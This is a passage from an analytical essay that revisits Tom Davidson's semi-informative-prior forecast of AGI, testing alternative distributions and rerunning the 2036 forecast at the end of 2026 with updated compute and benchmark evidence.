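2*n* / ((100 + *n*)(100 + 2*n*)).

On this model, the yearly chance of AGI rises through seven decades of failure, peaks in about the 71st year (2027), and then slowly falls. Until the peak, the growing chance that one requirement has already been met outweighs the evidence that the other is hard.

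The forecast doesn't fall, even though several things now have to go right, because the forecaster doesn't know how many remain. With two requirements and no AGI by 2020, there is a 56% chance that only one is left, and that one has about a 9% chance of being met by 2036. If both are left, the chance of meeting both is only 0.8%. The average is

0.56 × 8.9% + 0.44 × 0.8% ≈ 5.4%,

and nearly all of it comes from the case where one requirement is left.

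With a hundred requirements, this ignorance becomes less believable. To keep the century's total at 25%, each requirement must have a 42% chance of being met in its first year, which brings back much of the optimism that made Laplace's rule unacceptable. The forecaster would also expect about 98 of the hundred to have been met by 2020, despite having heard no news of them. However many requirements we add, though, the forecast never goes above about 7%.

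The result depends more on the choice to hold fixed the chance of success over a century. If the chance over the first 500 years is held fixed instead, assuming a hundred requirements lowers the central forecast from 4.2% to 2.9%, and the forecast of someone who started at 1/1000 from 1.5% to 0.1%. Davidson points out this route to a very low forecast and thinks it deserves some weight but not confidence. It implies less than a 0.5% chance of AGI in the first century of effort, well below the 3% that he considers overconfident for a serious field pursuing a central aim.

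He leaves the opposite case, in which any one of several routes would be enough, to future work. Modelling two independent routes is almost the same as using one rule with two virtual successes. With the century's total at 25%, two routes give about 4.4%.

### Requirements that must be met in order

Halpern thought the order of breakthroughs mattered more than their number. Davidson also tried a sequential model, in which work on each step begins only when the previous one is complete and at most one step can be completed per trial. The steps are again independent, so quick success on one isn't evidence that the next will be easy.

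He had to simulate this model because it has no simple general formula. As in the conjunctive model, the chance starts low and then rises, but it stays low for longer and rises further. With ten steps, the yearly chance passes that of the original rule after about 50 years. From then on, the two differ by at most a factor of about two, again assuming that both give the same chance over the first century.

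We can solve the two-step case directly if we treat time as continuous. The result for 2036 is 5.5%, almost the same as the 5.4% for two requirements that can be met in any order. The order matters little here because the forecaster doesn't know which step the field has reached, and only the last one may remain.

A long enough sequence of steps would make AGI by 2036 very unlikely. The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition reject that version of the model because nobody in 1956 could reasonably have claimed that AGI needed too many steps to complete in 64 years. Someone who disagrees about what was reasonable to believe in 1956 can use the same model to justify a very low forecast.

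### When the forecaster knows what is missing

Halpern's three breakthroughs make a large difference if someone can say that all three are still to come. Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule for each requirement and learns that several independent ones remain unmet after 64 years. Each has a 16/81 chance of being met by the end of 2036, and these chances multiply:

| Requirements known to be unmet | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
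|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

So three missing requirements are enough to bring the forecast below 1%, even with Laplace's very optimistic starting estimate. The chance by 2120 remains substantial because a century gives each requirement time to be met. Arguing from missing requirements is the best way to defend the view that AGI is unlikely soon, but it relies on knowledge of the state of the technology, which the recluse lacks.

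The model also relies heavily on the requirements being independent. If one general method would meet all three, the forecast would go back to 20%. Davidson also points out that if there were originally a thousand requirements and researchers had met 997 of them, the forecast would still be 0.8%, because the model doesn't treat those successes as evidence that the last three will be easy.

We can see how much that matters by assuming that all requirements share a single unknown yearly chance of being met. If the forecaster considers only the three missing requirements, the record for that shared chance is 192 failures, and the forecast drops to 0.2%. If seven other requirements were each met in their 20th year, those successes count as well, and the forecast rises to about 4%. So relaxing independence can raise or lower the forecast, depending on how the rest of the project went.

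Davidson suggests that a low forecast might be more plausible if researchers had been attempting the missing requirements for only about five years, though he didn't model it. Under Laplace's rule, such a short record of failure would raise the forecast. After five years of failure, a requirement has a 73% chance of being met in the next 16 years, and three independent requirements have a 38% chance of all being met. The forecast is low only if each requirement is assumed to be hard from the outset. For instance, if each has a 1/50 chance of being met in its first year of attempts, the chance for all three falls to 1.2%.

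### How much the shape matters

The conjunctive model is one test of the claim that any reasonable distribution would give a forecast within a factor of two. Davidson suspects the claim is true but says his argument for it isn't watertight. The claim requires holding fixed how hard AGI looked at the outset, how strongly failure counts against it, and how fast effort will grow.

One way to test it further is to give several distributions the same 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years and compare their forecasts after 64 years of failure:

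| Shape of the forecast made in 1956 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 10 years | 0.4% |
| Pareto, starting after one failed year | 1.4% |
| Davidson's update rule with one virtual success | 4.2% |
| Geometric (the same known chance every year) | 4.5% |
| Uniform (equal probability for each year, as seen from 1956) | 4.8% |
| Two independent requirements | 5.4% |
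| Normal, with a standard deviation of 30 years | 6.1% |
| Underlying chance that rises in proportion to the years since 1956 | 6.3% |
| 100 independent requirements | 6.9% |

Seven of the nine forecasts are within a factor of two of 4.2%. One of these seven assumes that the tenth year of research is ten times as promising as the first, which best matches the objection from cumulative progress, and it raises the forecast by half. Correcting the assumption of equal trials therefore tends to make AGI by 2036 look more likely, even if the objection was raised as a reason for doubt.

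The Pareto distribution fails the test because it has only one adjustable number, α, which corresponds to the number of virtual successes. Limiting the chance in the first century to 25% requires an α of about 0.06, far below the range of 0.5 to 1 that Davidson accepts. With α at 1, the distribution gives the same 20% as the time-invariant rule. He can fairly exclude both versions, since one gives failure too much weight and the other makes AGI look too easy at the start.

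The narrow normal distribution fails for a different reason. It is centred on 2063 with a standard deviation of ten years, so a forecaster using it in 1956 would have been confident about the decade or two in which AGI would arrive. Davidson's claim doesn't cover forecasts like this, which single out 2020 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely, but he thinks nobody relying on the recluse's evidence could justify one.

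His own comparison of shapes holds the first-trial probability fixed instead of the chance over a century, and it contains an error that hides another exception. The table is supposed to give the chance of AGI by 2036 if there has been none by 2020. For the uniform distribution, he simply multiplies the yearly probability by 16, which leaves out the 64 years that failure has ruled out. The corrected figures are in the last column:

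| First-trial probability | Update rule | Geometric | Uniform, as printed | Uniform, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

At 1/300 or below, the correction makes little difference and the claim holds. At 1/100, the uniform distribution's forecast is five times that of the update rule. A constant probability of 1/100 a year adds up to certainty in 2056, so at the end of 2020 all the remaining probability is spread over 36 years, 16 of them before 2037.

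Davidson lists eleven alternative distributions that he thought his framework couldn't approximate, but his own rule produces at least two of them. It becomes the Lomax distribution when the trials are very short, and the Yule–Simon distribution when there is exactly one virtual failure. The conjunctive model covers a third, since it approaches a Fréchet distribution as the number of requirements grows. At most eight remain untested, including the log-normal, which he thinks could be reasonable for someone who has an end-point.

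### End-points

An end-point is a date, or an amount of effort, by which the forecaster is nearly certain of success. Britain's next general election has one, because the law sets a latest date. The update rule handles such beliefs badly, as it does with evolution's computation. Because the rule has a long tail, it can make success nearly certain by the end-point only by putting too much probability near the start.

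Suppose someone in 1956 was 95% sure that AGI would arrive by the end of 2056. With one virtual success, the update rule can match this only if it gives AGI even odds of arriving within about five years. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 19% chance of AGI by 2036, while spreading the 95% evenly over the century gives a 39% chance. The gap widens as the deadline approaches. If there were still no AGI at the end of 2046, the update rule would give a 10% chance of success in the last ten years, and the even spread would give 66%.

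Davidson recommends a different distribution in such cases, such as a uniform one over dates. The log-uniform prior over computation serves the same purpose when the end-point is an amount of effort. Davidson sees no such end-point for AGI in the evidence the recluse is allowed.

The critic's account of the light bulb also matters most here. A sharp threshold after which success is almost inevitable changes the forecast only if someone can say, at least roughly, when it will come. That date gives them an end-point, and the years of failure before it are no longer evidence against success.

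Even a small weight on a deadline can change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave 90% weight to the central calendar-year rule and 10% to the hypothesis that AGI would certainly arrive by the end of 2056, with each year until then equally likely. By 2020, the failure to build AGI would have cut the weight on the deadline hypothesis to about 5%. But that hypothesis would then give a 44% chance of AGI by 2036, raising the combined forecast to 6.1%, from 4.2% under the calendar-year rule alone.

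## Rerunning the forecast at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, Davidson's recluse will have heard 70 times that nobody has built AGI. If that message is right, the six failures since 2020 barely change the calendar-year rule. From a starting estimate of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following year has gone from 1/364 to 1/370. The forecast for 2036 has dropped further:

| Starting estimate | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2036 | Forecast for 2036 made at the end of 2020 |
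|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% | 1.5% |

In the central case, the forecast drops almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. A forecaster who ignored the six failures would still give 2.7%. The failures provide little information because, under the rule, AGI had only a 1.6% chance of arriving in those years.

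Davidson had calculated that the forecast from his full mixture of rules would drop to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. That figure relies on his 2020 projections for research and computation, but computation has grown much faster than he projected.

### Computation ahead of schedule

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Davidson's cautious assumption for 2036 is a $100 million run, which would use 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that year's prices. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about three quarters of that amount eleven years earlier.

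The yearly rates show the same gap. Davidson's cautious case implies that the record grows about 1.6-fold a year, and the aggressive case implies about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Poleg's chart in *Frontier training compute*, based on Epoch AI's database, follows the record to August 2026 and still shows exponential growth, though he warns that the recent estimates are uncertain.

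For the compute rules, each further order of magnitude without AGI is a substantial failure. The evolution rule starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP and gives even odds of AGI by 10⁴¹. Its chance of success somewhere between GPT-3 and Grok 4 was

3.22 / (20 + 2.48 + 3.22) ≈ 12.5%.

The record training run has also used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Davidson assigns to the first 30 years of a human brain, without producing AGI. So the lifetime figure was much too low as a guess at the compute AGI needs.

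The record of training compute may include overestimates. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Outside estimates for other companies could also be too high. But Kaplan said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

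Errors of this size have little effect on a rule that counts orders of magnitude. If training Grok 4 took only a third of the computation Epoch AI estimates, the evolution rule gives 10.9% instead of 12.5%. If some company has secretly trained a model with ten times as much computation as Grok 4, the rule gives 15.8%.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for the choice of trial. Under the compute rule, a model that advances the field without breaking the compute record adds no trials. By Anthropic's account, some of the 2026 Claude models did this, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for their efficiency. Davidson's researcher-year rule is meant to capture such progress, so the case for mixing the rules is stronger than it was in 2021.

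### The mixture with new inputs

We keep Davidson's assumption that the number of researchers grows by 11% a year. Under the researcher-year rule, AGI then had a 3.2% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2026, and has a 5.1% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If the number of researchers has instead grown by 21% a year since 2020, as attendance at the largest conferences did in the 2010s, and keeps growing at that rate, the chances are about 4% and 8%.

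Computation in 2036 is harder to guess. The table keeps Davidson's original levels for spending of $1 billion and $100 billion, which correspond to 6.5 × 10²⁷ and 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and counts 3.2 orders of failure since GPT-3:

| Rule | Weight at the end of 2026 | Chance it gave to AGI from 2021 to 2026 | 2027 to 2036, record reaches 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 2027 to 2036, record reaches 6.5 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
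| Calendar years | 34% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 26% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Compute, *X* = 5 | 4% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Compute, human lifetime | 6% | 8.2% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Compute, evolution | 16% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| AGI is impossible | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Central mixture | 100% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The 3.1% is almost certainly too low. At fivefold growth a year, the record would pass 6.5 × 10²⁷ about 19 months after Grok 4. If that growth continued for the whole decade, the mixture would give 7.1%, which is too high. A record run in 2036 would then cost about $55 trillion, even if one cost only $100 million today and prices fell as Davidson projected.

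The method therefore supports a forecast of around 5% at the end of 2026, close to the 4.6% that Davidson calculated in advance, although the inputs have changed a good deal. Rapid growth in computation added more failures than he had projected, which lowers the forecast, but it also makes many more trials likely by 2036, which raises it.

### Is the message still true?

All of this assumes that 2026 was the 70th failure. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, many chief executives have suggested that AGI is already here. The article names none of them and says such talk may be premature.

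Whether they are right depends largely on the definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. A still lower standard would require only that an AI do most intellectual tasks better than a typical person. The case that AGI already exists is strongest under that kind of definition, since AI models now solve research problems in mathematics that very few people could attempt.

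Davidson's definition is stricter. It requires a system to match the best human on virtually every cognitive task, so excellence in mathematics can't make up for failure on other tasks.

The Remote Labor Index measures some of that failure by giving AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do and counting how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models it listed. The best agent still fell short on nearly three projects in five, and the standard was a competent professional rather than the best in the world.

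One might object that Davidson also accepts a collection of programs, and that choosing the best agent for each project would give a higher score than any single agent gets. Companies also have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helps answer that objection. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People make those contributions, and training models is a cognitive task, so Anthropic did not have AGI by Davidson's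 definition at the time of the review.

It is harder to say what the systems lack. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but says that each is debatable. The models of 2026 may have closed some of those gaps. But the argument that AGI is absent requires only a list of tasks that people still do better.

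The recluse should still allow for a small chance that the message is wrong. If *q* is the probability that AGI already exists, the chance that it exists by the end of 2036 is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2.6%

under the calendar-year rule. A value of just 3% for *q* raises the forecast to 5.6%. Doubt about whether the 70th trial really failed can therefore matter more than everything the rule learned from the other 69.

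### How strong the excluded evidence must be

A prior has to be combined with the rest of the evidence, and in 2021 Davidson gave some examples of how to do this. He thought the forecast for the next few years should be lower because AI systems were still far from being able to run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his rules, and Cotra's forecast gave slightly higher ones, so anyone who trusted these sources should raise their own forecast. Economic trends could count either way, because American income per person had grown very steadily for 150 years, while some models of the world economy projected a sharp acceleration.

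Bayes' theorem shows how strong such evidence has to be. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put a provisional 65% on "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His target is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do, which is easier than Davidson's. A probability of 65% means odds of 1.86 to 1. The calendar-year rule's 1/370 for 2027 means odds of 1 to 369. To get from one to the other takes a Bayes factor of

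1.86 × 369 ≈ 690.

Other forecasts require smaller factors. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computation have central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. A forecast of even odds by the end of 2036 requires a factor of 37, and one of even odds by the end of 2047 requires about 18. These forecasts therefore all rely mainly on evidence that the recluse hasn't seen.

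Perhaps the prior was simply too low. Changing it helps less than one might expect:

| Prior for 2027 | Probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, from 1/300 | 0.27% | about 690 |
| Calendar years, from 1/100 | 0.59% | about 310 |
| Central mixture, with fivefold growth in the record | 0.83% | about 220 |
| Laplace's rule | 1.4% | about 130 |
| Evolution rule alone, with fivefold growth in the record | 2.6% | about 70 |

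With one virtual success and a count starting in 1956, the 70 failures limit the chance for the next year to 1/71 whatever the starting estimate, so the factor can't fall below 130. Legg's weaker target deserves a higher starting estimate than 1/300, but even Laplace's absurdly optimistic estimate explains only a factor of about five out of the 690. Evidence about AI itself has to account for the rest.

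### Soon or next year

There is plenty of evidence of rapid progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding of a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and that AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

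These results all come from the same few families of models, so multiplying a separate Bayes factor for each would count the same progress several times. They also bear on two questions that a single Bayes factor does not distinguish: whether AGI is near, and whether it will arrive in 2027 in particular.

Suppose that the present state of AI proved that AGI will arrive within the next *K* years but gave no hint of which year. The forecaster then discards all the probability beyond *K* years and rescales what remains. From a starting estimate of 1/300, the results are:

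| AGI is certain within | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 100% |
| 20 years | 5.3% | 51% |
| 50 years | 2.3% | 22% |
| 100 years | 1.3% | 12% |

Someone who thinks that systems like today's could only appear in the last 20 years before AGI should therefore put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 50%. The starting estimate hardly affects this figure, which is 50% with a starting estimate of 1/1000 and 56% with Laplace's 1/2. Davidson advises against using his rule with end-points such as a latest date for AGI, and setting one makes most of the work on reference classes irrelevant.

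The limit is the weak step, because nobody has watched a civilisation build AGI and so nobody knows how long before AGI an AI could do two fifths of freelance projects. Past fields have sometimes stalled just short of a goal. But the calendar-year rule puts the median wait at 369 years from now, and it is hard to believe that systems this capable typically precede AGI by centuries. Observed progress can therefore plausibly supply a factor of 37.

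A forecast for 2027 alone needs much stronger evidence. Even certainty that AGI will arrive within ten years gives only a 10% chance that it arrives in the first year, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 42. Reaching 65% requires a further factor of about 16 in favour of 2027 over the other nine years. General signs of rapid progress can't provide that, because they would be about as likely if AGI were coming in 2030. Getting that further factor would require a trend that reaches the target at a definite time.

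The Remote Labor Index allows a crude extrapolation. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and 13 months later Anthropic reported a score of 41.3%. If the score rises by the same number of percentage points in the next 13 months, it will reach 80% in December 2027. If the odds of an agent completing a project instead grow by the same factor as before, the score will reach 95% by then. Both extrapolations rely on just two results, from different testers, and the second also assumes that the remaining projects are no harder for agents than the ones they can already complete.

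A score of 95% might well satisfy Legg's definition. It would not satisfy Davidson's, which requires work as good as the best human's and covers many tasks that nobody sends to a freelancer. The jump from 1/370 to 65% is therefore easier to defend for Minimal AGI than for AGI as the rule defines it. The evidence raises the probability of AGI in Davidson's sense by 2036 far above 5%, but it is much less informative about 2027.

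### How much weight forecasters give the method

Forecasters now rely mostly on evidence that the recluse lacks. The RAND review's methods chapter covers expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, compute-based models, and trend extrapolation, but has no heading for reference-class priors. Mowshowitz bases his estimate that AI may be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement on what he calls a naive extrapolation of METR's results, and he doesn't use a base rate.

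An older complaint is that funders took the method too seriously. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, one critic had the impression that the funder expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median AI safety researcher did. The critic suspected that funders dismissed the difference as researcher bias and gave far too much weight to Davidson's report.

The critic called this picture of funders' thinking very crude and gave no figures for how much weight funders had put on it. Davidson presented 8% as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence he had left out, and much of that evidence supported a higher figure. Another participant agreed that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the safety community, but thought the wider world had stronger biases in the opposite direction, such as the fear of sounding like a crackpot. They preferred to settle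 the matter by arguing about AI directly. That preference is reasonable now that there is so much direct evidence, though it was easier to dispute in 2021.

The critic also argued, more specifically, that funders should discard priors of this kind because they failed to predict progress to the level of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The critic described the test and AGI as the two traditional goals of large engineering projects in AI.

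Suppose we had applied the rule to the Turing test, using the same start date as for AGI, and a machine first passed the test between 2021 and 2026. The rule would have given that about a 3.6% chance with a starting estimate of 1/100, or 1.6% with 1/300. If a rival forecaster had given it a 50% chance, we should increase that forecaster's weight relative to the rule by a factor of about 14 to 31.

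That would count against the method, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Davidson made no forecast for the Turing test, and would have given an easier goal a higher starting estimate. The critic also chose the milestone after seeing how much progress AI had made towards it. A fair comparison would need a list of goals drawn up in advance, including those that AI has still not reached.

### Testing it on past technologies

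Davidson proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but he published it without running the test. Five years later, Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting as a whole still lacked resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

The 2021 forecast's projections of training compute were much too low, as Grok 4 shows. But this was a mistake in the inputs, and a forecaster could correct it without changing the update rule.

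The mathematical conjectures that AI Impacts followed provide a rough test of how the rule responds to failure. Mathematicians resolved half of them within about 117 years. A rule with one virtual success and a starting estimate of 1/118 matches that median, and predicts that a third of the conjectures would still be open after 234 years and a quarter after 351 years. The exponential curve that fits the data predicts a quarter and an eighth. For these problems at least, the rule lowers its estimate too much after failures, and more virtual successes would fit better. If AGI were similar enough to these conjectures that its 70 failures could be ignored, the forecast for the next ten years, with a starting estimate of 1/300, would rise from 2.6% to 3.3%.

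Conjectures are the reference class that least resembles AGI, so a serious test would have to use technologies, and it would need many of them. Suppose the method gives each of ten projects an 8% chance of success within 16 years. Even if 8% is exactly right, there is a 43% chance that none succeeds. Distinguishing a true rate of 8% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence takes about 180 projects, and more if they tend to succeed or fail together.

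The tester would also have to set the starting estimates without using hindsight. Anyone judging how promising antibiotics looked in 1900 already knows that they worked, and will find it hard to ignore that. Lists of predictions from the time solve the problem of which projects to include, but someone still has to choose a starting estimate for each one.

Whether AGI arrives by 2036 is only one outcome. If one forecaster gave it a 50% chance in 2021 and another gave it 8%, its arrival would favor the first by a factor of about six, and its failure to arrive would favor the second by a factor of 1.8. Neither result is strong enough to overturn a firm opinion about whose method was better.

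The starting estimate is just as hard to test this way. If AGI arrives in 2027, the 71st year of trying, that would favour a starting estimate of 1/100 over one of 1/1000 by a factor of only four, because the probability in 1956 of first success in that year was 0.34% under the higher estimate and 0.09% under the lower. Ten more years without AGI would favour the lower estimate by a factor of 1.05.
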